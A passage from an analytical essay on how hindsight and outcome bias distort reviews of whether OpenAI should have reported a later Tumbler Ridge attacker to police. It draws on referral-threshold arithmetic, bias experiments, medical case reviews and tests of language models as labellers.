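O'Leary wrote that OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered the account today. The people who reached that conclusion knew what the user later did, and a flexible rule makes it easier for that knowledge to influence their judgment. OpenAI could reduce this problem by mixing the June 2025 record with records of other banned accounts, giving them to reviewers who did not recognise it, and counting how many reviewers chose to refer it.

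Even if the conclusion is correct, it is weak evidence that the rule is good, because many other rules would also catch this account, including one that referred every account banned for violence. When someone writes or revises a rule with a particular case in mind, the rule is almost certain to catch that case, so the case is useful mainly for exposing a mistake if the rule still misses it. To evaluate the new rule, we would also need to know how many other accounts it would refer, and how many of those belong to people who would never have hurt anyone.

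An invented example shows why that figure matters. Suppose staff review 20,000 accounts flagged for violence in a year, and 10 of the users later attack someone. The strict rule misses the account that prompted the change, but both wider rules catch it.

| Invented example | Accounts referred | Later attackers among them | Extra referrals per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 100 | 3 | |
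| Flexible rule | 400 | 6 | 100 |
| Broad rule | 4,000 | 9 | 1,200 |

Someone who knows only that the new rule catches the account can't tell whether the company has adopted the flexible rule or the broad one.

Whether either is worth adopting depends on how bad a referral is compared with an attack. Let p be the chance that a user will attack, e the chance that a referral would prevent it, H the harm of an attack and c the harm of a referral to the user and everyone else it affects. A referral does more good than harm when:

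p × e × H > c, or equivalently p > c / (e × H)

If police would stop half of the attacks they were told about, and a referral is a thousandth as bad as an attack, a referral breaks even when the chance that it concerns a future attacker is 0.001 / 0.5, or 1 in 500. The flexible rule's extra referrals pass this test, since 1 in 100 of them concerns a future attacker. The 3,600 referrals that the broad rule adds to the flexible rule fail it, since they include only 3 attackers, or 1 in 1,200. The broad rule's 4,000 referrals still pass on average, because they include 9 attackers, or 1 in 444. Judging a change in threshold therefore requires looking at the referrals it added, because the good referrals that the company was already making can raise the overall average enough to pass.

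The same calculation also supports the critics on one point. At a break-even of 1 in 500, a rule could be worth having even if nearly everyone reported under it was harmless, so a large number of false alarms would not by itself show that the old threshold was right. People will disagree about the figure of one thousandth, particularly if they have experienced a needless police visit or lost a child.

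### The promised second look

OpenAI may already be able to count the extra referrals. After a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March 2026, Solomon said Altman had agreed to apply the new standards to previously flagged cases and report any that met them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, and that he said Altman had told him reassessments were under way. OpenAI would not comment on the request.

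Such a review would be unusually informative because it would apply the old and new criteria to the same accounts, showing how many more accounts the new criteria would refer. OpenAI had also not reported most of these users to police, and months had passed in which some of them might have committed violence. Researchers could therefore compare which users the new criteria would refer with what users did without a referral, although a ban may also have affected their behaviour.

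The review would give a much better count of extra referrals than of extra attackers caught. Attacks are so rare that a year of flagged Canadian accounts might include only one attacker's account, the one already known. If so, researchers would have to exclude that account from any estimate of how many attackers the new rule catches, because it prompted the review. They could still learn whether the new criteria would send five or five thousand more Canadian accounts to the police each year, which would settle much of the argument.

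Canada's AI Safety Institute is another possible source. *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported in April that the institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report. Reading the protocols could show whether the criteria are clear and sensible, but finding out how often they lead to correct decisions would also require data on the accounts that reviewers had judged under them.

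### What staff thought in June 2025

The plaintiffs have a kind of evidence that was missing from the Brooks and Raine disputes. According to BetaKit, The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI employees had discussed alerting Canadian police but decided against it. Seven families filed the first lawsuits, accusing the company and Altman of negligence, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026). Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI denies the claims.

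British Columbia filed its own suit in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. It seeks damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, says the province alleges that safety team members recommended contacting police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The suit cites OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for this allegation, so it does not independently confirm the newspaper's reporting.

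If the allegation is true, it is stronger evidence against hindsight bias than any later analysis of the chats could be, because a reviewer who wrote in June 2025 that the police should know about this user did not know that an attack would follow. The note would be direct evidence that the danger was detectable, at least by a trained human reader. It would also suggest that OpenAI has been fixing the wrong problem. If the people who read the account thought it warranted a call to the police, and executives decided otherwise, then the problem was who made the final decision, and more flexible criteria would not change that.

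A dated message or case file entry is stronger evidence than an employee's memory, which can change after a massacre. The employee may remember a passing worry as a firm recommendation to call the police. The courts may eventually obtain a written record. Ideally, it would show how confident the reviewer was and what action they proposed, because "we should think about telling someone" and "call the police today" are very different judgments.

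A judgment recorded beforehand removes hindsight bias, but outcome selection remains. The public knows about this recommendation because an attack followed. Otherwise, no whistleblower would have described the argument to a newspaper. If the same staff recommended calling the police about three accounts that month, their judgment would look impressive and overruling them reckless. If they recommended it for 300, and the other 299 users harmed nobody, the executives' caution would be easier to understand, though they might still have been wrong.

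OpenAI presumably has records that could settle this. For every account that staff escalated in 2025, including those the company was right not to report, it could list what the reviewers recommended, what the company decided and what is known about the user since. If violence was much more common among users whom staff had wanted to report than among the other escalated users, the staff could tell dangerous users from others. The decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account was also made before the outcome was known, and one terrible result is weak evidence about whose judgment was generally better.

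### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI argues that it did not see enough in June 2025 to justify a referral. It also told BetaKit that reporting too readily, or "overenforcement", can distress young people and their families and raise privacy concerns. Altman later apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (Fortune, 2026). Treating the apology as proof that the original decision was unreasonable would be outcome bias, because anyone would regret even a reasonable decision after eight deaths.

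In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues against wider reporting. He points out that OpenAI found a possible risk in the account and that staff discussed what to do. Reporting would have been better in hindsight, he writes, but people should judge the company on its processes and whether it followed them. He worries that low standards for reporting could expose users to police investigations "or worse", and that rules written for chatbots would spread to email, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies now handle nearly everything people write. He would start by requiring companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of reports they make to the authorities each year.

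Judging the process is a sensible remedy for outcome bias, but it does not necessarily favour OpenAI. British Columbia's central allegation is that leaders overrode the people whose job was to assess the account. A company can also follow a bad process faithfully, so a evaluation has to consider whether the process was likely to find dangerous people without unacceptable drawbacks. That requires the same missing figures.

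Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that policies made in response to a horrific crime may fail to prevent similar ones and may create new harms. He added that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of the worrying material that passes through platforms like ChatGPT. His point bears on the claim by British Columbia's premier, David Eby, that the attack could have been prevented, because a referral prevents an attack only if the police take it seriously, have grounds to act and do something that works. The public record of the June 2025 account does not establish any of this. A court will have to consider it knowing what happened, and psychologists have tested mock jurors in that position.

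BetaKit reports that the technology commentator Amber Mac objected to the comparison with email because chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. This is a good objection, since a company whose product takes part in a conversation arguably has more responsibility for what follows than one that delivers a message. Eby also argues that companies should not set their own thresholds when they face no apparent consequences for missing them. OpenAI's new criteria are voluntary, and The Next Web (2026) points out that the company can reverse them at any time. Both arguments support giving someone outside the company a say over the threshold, but they don't show where it should be.

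### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement omits the countries involved, the number of referrals that led to arrests or charges, the total for any earlier quarter, and the number of users referred.

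The figure works out at a little over two referrals a day, from a service that O'Leary says has hundreds of millions of users. At that rate, the flood of referrals that Geist feared has not happened under the current criteria. The figure is roughly the kind of aggregate count that Geist recommended, but without an earlier total, it cannot show whether the change in criteria doubled the number of referrals or barely affected it.

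One of the two news stories OpenAI linked to support its claim shows how hard it is to score a referral. Rijo describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack officers. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

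The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail who would never have acted on what he wrote. The absence of an attack fits both accounts, because the police intervened. An arrest is also weak evidence, since the police may have made it largely because of the messages that OpenAI sent them. Evidence that investigators found independently of the chats, such as steps taken to carry out a plan, would be better.

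### What the first safety report would need

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. The company can evidently publish counts when it chooses to. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation for the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. The October announcement promised "relevant data" on violence without listing any measures, according to Rijo. To judge the threshold, readers would need at least these:

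| Figure | What readers could work out from it |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged, reviewed, banned, escalated and referred in each quarter since early 2025 | Whether referrals rose after the criteria changed, and at which stage |
| Older accounts that staff would refer only under the new criteria | How many referrals the change adds |
| What police found after each referral, including nothing of concern | Roughly how many referrals were needless |
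| Known attacks by users whom OpenAI had flagged but not referred, or had never flagged | How many dangerous users the process misses |
| Agreement between reviewers who do not know what happened next | Whether flexible criteria produce consistent decisions |
| Referrals that reviewers recommended and managers refused | Whether overruling staff is routine, and how those cases turned out |

Misses would be the hardest to count. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account only after the shooter's name became public, and most violent people never become widely known. The company would need help from the police to match known attackers with accounts, which would raise privacy problems. A count limited to widely reported attacks would be incomplete, but better than nothing if OpenAI disclosed that limitation.

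The report's timing also complicates comparisons. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end chats automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause accounts if this keeps happening. Since these measures were due to begin late in the reporting period, the half-year total will combine figures from before and after the change. Ending a chat early may calm some users, but it also leaves reviewers with less to read. If referrals fell in November, the cause could be less danger or less evidence, so monthly figures would be more useful than one total.

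OpenAI also plans to include anonymised examples of how violence-related harm appears in conversations. If it chooses only plots that a referral helped to stop, the examples will be another small set of cases selected by outcome, and each will probably look obvious. It could also include accounts that looked just as alarming to reviewers but turned out to be harmless.

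## Experiments on judging with and without the outcome

Anyone who rereads the Tumbler Ridge account now knows about the attack, which OpenAI's staff did not know about in June 2025. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgments, mostly by comparing how people judge the same story with different endings.

### One war with four endings

Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known of these experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff wanted an event they could reason about without knowing how it ended. The passage gave them grounds to expect almost any outcome. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains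 that suited their raids, and the older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains.

One group of 20 read only the passage. Four more groups of 20 read the passage plus a sentence giving the ending. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four were told a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the passage.

| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read this ending |
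|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the design with other students, using a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which made 24 comparisons in all. In every one, students who had read an ending rated it more probable than students who had read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it (the chance that it would happen divided by the chance that it wouldn't). Only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

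The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the relevance of each part of the passage from 1 to 7. In a Hebrew version, students who thought the British had won gave the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" an average of 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who had read no ending. A chat log has many more sentences than the passage that could seem relevant in hindsight. For example, a user's remark about being tired could look like a warning to a reader who knows that the user died, but seem unimportant to other readers.

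In a second experiment, 80 students read the stories with endings and were told to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported ending were still, on average, 9.2 percentage points higher than those of students who had not known it. The instruction removed little, if any, of the effect. The Gurkha story was an exception, with a gap of about one point that Fischhoff could explain only as sampling error. In one of the therapy cases, students who had read no ending gave one outcome a 39% chance, while students who were trying to ignore that outcome gave it 57%.

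The third experiment most closely resembles reviewing someone else's work. Another 94 students had to guess the answers given by students who did not know the ending. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points too high. A reviewer who insists that a moderator must have seen the danger is making the same kind of guess, usually without the moderator's estimate to check it against.

People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students remembered their estimates for events they believed had happened as higher than they actually were.

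### How large the effect is

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment on ignoring the ending with 890 people and found the bias again. On average, the two groups' estimates differed by 0.6 standard deviations (d = 0.60). If the estimates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knows the ending will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

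Other replications have been less successful. An online atlas of replications lists three for the original study, Fischhoff (1975), *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, and marks two as failures. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments with and without the ending, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of d = 0.12. The other failure, Pinto (2024), has a similar title and states its main result in almost the same words, so the two may well describe the same data, in which case they are not independent failures.

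The wider literature supports a modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, described the overall effect as small, with a correlation of 0.17. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are equal in size.

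The average effect across so many kinds of task may not apply to chat logs. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, and for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A conversation that preceded a suicide is a case history with a terrible outcome, so the effect could be smaller than 0.39. But it could also be larger, because participants in these experiments typically read a short passage, whereas someone looking for warnings in thousands of messages has far more material for building a convincing story.

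### Good decisions with bad results

Outcome bias, unlike hindsight bias, can occur even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by stating the probabilities. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

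Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The risk was 8% in both versions, so a changed view of the odds cannot easily explain the difference. Across all the cases, students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9.3%. They gave equal ratings in the rest, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

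That last problem suggests that the first study understated the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version.

| Who decided to operate | Average rating, patient lived | Average rating, patient died | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
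| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are two to three times the average for hindsight bias, though they come from a single scenario. The average rating was still above zero when the patient died, so people thought less of the decision but didn't generally call it wrong. No group read the case without an ending, so the study cannot show how much of the gap comes from a death lowering ratings and how much from a success raising them.

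People disagree about whether judging a decision by its outcome is a mistake. Baron and Hershey questioned the last eight students in the original study afterwards, and seven said that outcomes should not count, yet those seven still showed the bias. In the replication, only 44 people said that they should not take the outcome into account, and most were inclined to think they should. Some may have meant the possible outcomes a sensible physician would weigh, rather than the actual one. But if many reviewers of chatbot cases believe that a death makes the earlier decision worse, asking them to be fair will not change their ratings. They need a narrower question, such as whether the moderator should have acted, given what was in the file that day. Even that may not be enough, because the 44 people who rejected the use of outcomes also rated the decision higher when the patient lived (1.71)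 than when the patient died (0.96).

### A therapist and a violent patient

In the United States, a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have a legal duty to protect that person, which can mean warning them. If the patient then attacks, a jury may have to decide whether the therapist should have foreseen it. LaBine and LaBine (1996) described a therapist treating a potentially violent patient and varied the outcome. People who read that the patient had seriously hurt someone rated the violence as more foreseeable than people who read a harmless ending, and were more likely to call the therapist negligent.

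Both biases could contribute to such a verdict. The higher ratings of foreseeability point to hindsight bias but don't rule out outcome bias. Reviews of chatbot companies need a different check for each. Reviewers can measure hindsight bias by comparing estimates made with and without knowledge of the ending, but to measure outcome bias they need ratings of the decision at a stated level of risk.

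A verdict is also a yes-or-no decision, so a fairly small shift in estimated risk can reverse it. The earlier calculation about police referrals used a break-even chance of 1 in 500. Suppose a reviewer who did not know the ending would put a user's chance of attacking someone at 1 in 800 and conclude that no referral was needed. If knowing about the attack doubles the estimated odds, as in Fischhoff's first experiment, the same reviewer would put the chance at about 1 in 400 and conclude that the company should have called the police. Fischhoff's students were judging events that were much more likely, with average estimates between 6% and 44% before they heard an ending, so the doubling may not apply to an event as rare as an attack. Within that range, though, the ending shifted the odds more when it was less expected.

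### When an ending is evidence

One defense of hindsight is that people are simply learning from events, and Fischhoff accepted that this is sometimes reasonable. For example, a judge might know of four wars just like the one in the passage, two of which the Gurkhas won. On hearing that they won a fifth, the judge can raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha win from 50% to 60%.

The same reasoning can apply to a single event if the reader is unsure how likely it was. Let m be the reader's best estimate of the chance before learning the ending, and let v be the variance of the reader's uncertainty about that chance. After the event happens once, Bayes' rule gives:

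new estimate = m + v / m

If the reader is certain of the chance, as with a fair roulette wheel, v is zero and the estimate should not change. In the Gurkha story, the estimated chance of a British victory was 33.8% without the ending and 57.2% with it. That rise would be rational if a reader's uncertainty about the true chance had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, roughly that of someone who considers every chance from 0 to 100% equally plausible. Students who knew nothing about the war might well have been that unsure, so the first experiment doesn't by itself show that anyone reasoned badly.

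The later experiments are harder to defend in this way because they asked students what they, or other people, would have answered without knowing the ending. Everyone read the same passage, and Fischhoff could compare the guesses with answers from people who had not known the ending. Students who learn more about 19th-century warfare have good reason to change their view of the war, but little reason to change their view of what an uninformed student would have said about it.

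An outcome can also be legitimate evidence about a decision when the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had. Baron and Hershey give the example of a space-shuttle accident. People who know only that the shuttle was lost can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly. Similarly, most of the public has not seen the conversations in the Tumbler Ridge case, and the attack is some reason to think they were alarming. The outcome becomes weaker evidence once a reviewer has the full file that staff had in June 2025.

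Baron and Hershey also had people rate decisions about bets, so that the outcome could not reveal anything about what the decision maker had known. In one case, a man chose an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair wheel, over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

The reply therefore does not hold for a label meant to measure detectability, because nothing after the index time should affect that label. Later events can still be useful for building the next detector. If several people who died had made the same kind of apparently harmless remark, developers should investigate the pattern, then test it on conversations other than those in which they noticed it.

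### Warnings, reasons and blinding

Warning people about hindsight bias is easy but probably not enough. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect", and Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it.

*Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. In the study, 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals rated an offender's risk of reoffending from written cases. The novices showed hindsight bias, which a simple awareness exercise reduced, while the professionals showed no significant bias. But each group was split among three conditions, with an average of 16 or 17 people in each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate bias among the professionals. The researchers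 call the study exploratory, and it would be risky for a company to rely on its reviewers' experience because of these results.

Asking people to give reasons for each possible outcome has a better rationale. Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave neuropsychologists a case history with several possible diagnoses and told some of them which one was correct. Those who also had to write down a reason for each diagnosis were less likely to show hindsight bias. The exercise makes people recall evidence that they overlook once they know the answer. A reviewer of a chat log might have to write down why the same conversation could have been followed by no incident, perhaps because the user had said similar things for a year or had made plans for the following week. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* also suggests that helping people to reconstruct their past perspective might reduce the bias.

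Hiding the outcome from labellers prevents hindsight bias, so it doesn't have to be corrected afterwards. Like Fischhoff's first group of students, the labellers make their estimates without knowing the outcome, so it can't raise those estimates. Hiding the outcome also prevents outcome bias, provided reviewers judge the decision before learning the result.

Hiding the outcome takes more than removing it from the file. If labellers know that every conversation in the set preceded a death, they know how each one ended. Blinding works only if the set also includes harmless conversations, in a proportion that the labellers can't guess. The person who chooses the passages also needs to be blind to the outcome or follow a fixed rule, because showing a labeller only the twenty most worrying messages strongly hints at the outcome. When full blinding is impossible, reviewers can at least record an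 estimate before they read the outcome, so that they don't have to rely on memory for their original judgment.

### Language models as labellers

A language model labelling a complete transcript can see how it ends, as a person can. Research on hindsight bias in models is recent, and its results conflict. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), Malberg and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight. Matsuura and colleagues (2026), working with clinical timelines, reported that judgments shifted with the outcome as hindsight bias would predict.

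Jhang ran an experiment much like Fischhoff's, with a plan published in October 2026 before the main data collection. It used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. In separate calls, so that it could not remember its earlier answers, a model estimated the chance of a consequence under four conditions:

| What the model read | What it had to estimate |
|---|---|
| The situation only | How likely the consequence is |
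| The situation and what happened | How likely it would have seemed from the situation alone, setting the outcome aside |
| The situation and what happened | The same retrospective question, with no instruction to set the outcome aside |
| The situation and what happened | How likely the consequence is, now that it has happened |

Jhang predicted that models would show hindsight bias in the second condition. Instead, all four model setups that went forward to this test gave the outcome a lower probability, on average, when they tried to set it aside than when they had never seen it. The smallest drop within each confidence interval was 1.2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.3 and 2.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort.

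The models may have been overcorrecting, but Jhang does not identify a cause. The situations come from a public data set that the models may have seen in training, and the wording of the retrospective question may also have affected the results. Jhang had set 5 points in advance as the smallest shift of practical interest, and did not show that any of the drops exceeded it.

Small changes to the prompt shifted the estimates about as much as the ending did. Removing the instruction to set the outcome aside raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 points and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort by 0.9. Adding these increases to the earlier drops would still leave Flash below its original estimate, but could put Sonnet as much as 2 points above its own. Asking Flash at high effort for five weighted estimates instead of one raised its result by 4.5 points.

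One model, gpt-oss-120b, also had trouble with a simpler task. In the fourth condition the correct answer was 100%, because the model had just read that the consequence had happened. When it had to give five weighted estimates instead of one, its answers were 10.7 points further from 100%, so its average in that format must have been below 90%. A labeller that does not fully use a stated fact may also fail to ignore one reliably.

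These were ordinary situations described in a sentence or two, so the results may not carry over to a long conversation that ended in a suicide. Matsuura and colleagues' clinical material is closer to that task, and the shift there was towards the outcome. Together, the studies give no basis for a standard correction, such as subtracting a few points from every label. An instruction to ignore the ending might push the labels too low.

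Developers can use Fischhoff's design to measure how knowing the outcome affects labels on their own transcripts. Suppose a model reads 200 transcripts, each cut off at the index time, and labels 30% of them high-risk. In fresh calls, it labels 42% high-risk when a note says that the user later died, and 26% when a note says that the user was well a year later. In this invented example, labels made with knowledge of the deaths would overstate how often the danger could be seen by 12 percentage points. They would also understate the performance of a detector that had no access to the endings, because it would be marked as missing transcripts that seemed dangerous only to a labeller who knew about the death. Training a detector on those labels might cause it to flag vague remarks and produce more false alarms.

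The labels to keep are those made without knowledge of the outcome. Hiding the outcome from a model by cutting the transcript short is easier than blinding a person, and a model can label the same conversation again without remembering its first attempt. But the model may already know what happened. Adam Raine's death and the Tumbler Ridge attack were in the news around the world, and a model trained since then might recognise a conversation from a few details. Jhang cites work by Li and colleagues (2026) on the limits of having models simulate ignorance of events from before their training cutoff. For famous cases, researchers would do better to use a model whose training ended before the event, even if it is weaker.

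## Medical reviews of bad outcomes: anaesthesia and missed cancers

Doctors regularly review one another's bad outcomes, and they have measured how much knowing the outcome changes their judgments. Radiologists have developed a way to reread old images without relying on hindsight, and most of that method would also work for transcripts.

### The same anaesthetic, a different injury

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, started with 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anaesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets. The reviewers, 112 practising anaesthetists who did not know the study's purpose, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate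 or impossible to judge. According to Cooper, in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the cases came from closed malpractice claims and each reviewer saw only one version of a case.

Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent.

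The researchers had invented one of the two endings in every pair, so reviewers could not justify their harsher ratings by saying that the worse ending was evidence of something missing from the file.

Cooper also reports a companion study in which pairs of reviewers independently examined the same claims. Their agreement was slight for temporary injuries and fair to good for permanent ones, but the higher agreement may only reflect a shared tendency to condemn the care when the harm was lasting. This matters for test sets built from incidents, because high agreement among labellers is usually taken as a sign of quality. If all the labellers know that the user died, they may agree because they share the same bias.

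Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, ran a similar experiment with 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners. Each doctor rated four cases, which ranged from excellent to poor care, and read a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. The ending made a significant difference to the ratings in every case except the one with excellent care, which involved a patient with a headache.

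| Case and quality of care | Rated adequate, bad ending | Rated adequate, no ending | Rated adequate, good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Unlike the bypass experiment, this one can show whether the good or the bad outcome caused the gap. The bad outcome accounted for nearly all of it when the care was good. When the care was poor, most doctors rejected it anyway, and the good outcome had the larger effect, tripling the share who found the care adequate. Reviewers of chatbot logs could likewise accept a terrible reply because the user turned out to be fine.

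The doctors also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. For the patient with abdominal pain, the average estimate was 14.9% among those who read no ending and 32.4% among those who read the bad one, so hindsight bias was present alongside outcome bias. In the headache case the estimates were 6.6% and 8.0%, which did not differ significantly. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors recognised this outcome as rare whatever ending they read. That might mean hindsight has less effect on estimates for very unlikely events, such as an attack by a chatbot user. But the headache case also had the best care, which may be the reason instead, and one case is not enough to tell.

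### Tumours that were visible earlier

After diagnosing a cancer, doctors often review the patient's earlier images, and they often find the tumour there. In the 1970s, the Mayo Lung Project screened male smokers with chest X-rays and sputum tests every four months. Maskell (2018), in *Impossible errors*, recounts that a later review of 50 cancers in the outer parts of the lung found that 90% were visible on at least one earlier X-ray. In another screening programme, Heelan and colleagues found evidence of cancer on earlier films for 65% of the tumours that routine annual screening had detected. The problem remains with CT, which produces sharper images. *Retrospective review of lung cancers diagnosed in annual rounds* covers 104 patients who had CT scans, and 80 of the cancers were visible on a previous scan. Radiologists had overlooked 56 of these and had noticed the other 24 without calling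 them malignant.

Maskell, a former president of the Royal College of Radiologists, argues that perhaps most of the Mayo cases were "impossible errors". He describes a woman whose scan shows a tumour in her colon. A radiologist who knows exactly where to look can find something like a polyp on her earlier scan for suspected kidney stones. Maskell says no reader could have identified it at the time, although it is undeniably in the image.

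This differs from the errors in Fischhoff's experiments because the reviewer is right about what the image contains. The mistake is to conclude that someone could have detected a sign because it was present. A reviewer who knows the tumour's location can check that spot on every earlier film, and needs to find only one faint shadow on one of them. The original radiologist had to search the whole of each film and decide which of many faint shadows mattered. Similarly, an ominous remark in a long chat log is easier to pick out for a reviewer who knows what happened later.

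Being told where a tumour is changes how radiologists search. Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, had 12 radiologists read the same 40 chest images twice, two weeks apart. Before the first reading, the radiologists were told only that the patients had a cough. Before the second, they were told that every patient had a lung tumour six months later, and in which lobe, although half of the images were normal. On the second reading, they located more of the real nodules, but they also made more false marks inside the named lobe and fewer outside it. Overall, they were no better at telling abnormal images from normal ones. Everyone did the readings in the same order, so practice may explain part of the change, but it would not obviously produce more false marks in the named lobe.

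Prior knowledge may even affect what radiologists can see in an image. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, showed 34 radiologists mammograms with varying amounts of noise and had them judge whether each contained a mass or a calcification. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.60 on the noisiest images if they had already seen the clear version and 0.55 if they had not. The advantage is small, but it suggests that an expert witness who promises to disregard the later scan may be unable to see the earlier one as the original radiologist did.

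Detecting a missed tumour earlier would not necessarily have prevented a death. In the CT study, all the cancers that were visible in retrospect had been at stage I, the earliest main stage, on the previous scan, and 66 of the 80 were still at stage I when doctors diagnosed them. The US National Cancer Institute's article *Mayo Lung Project* reports that after 20 years the men who had been screened were no less likely to have died of lung cancer. The X-rays had found some tumours that would never have killed anyone. A risk detector could likewise flag real distress that would have passed without harm, or real danger that nobody knew how to avert.

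### Reading the earlier mammograms blind

Breast screening programmes have tested how much the method of review affects the number of cancers counted as missed. They focus on interval cancers, which are found between screenings in women whose last screening was negative. Some of these cancers did not exist at the time of the screening, and others are invisible on a mammogram even at diagnosis. The rest left some trace on the earlier images, and reviewers have to decide whether it was clear enough for the cancer to count as missed.

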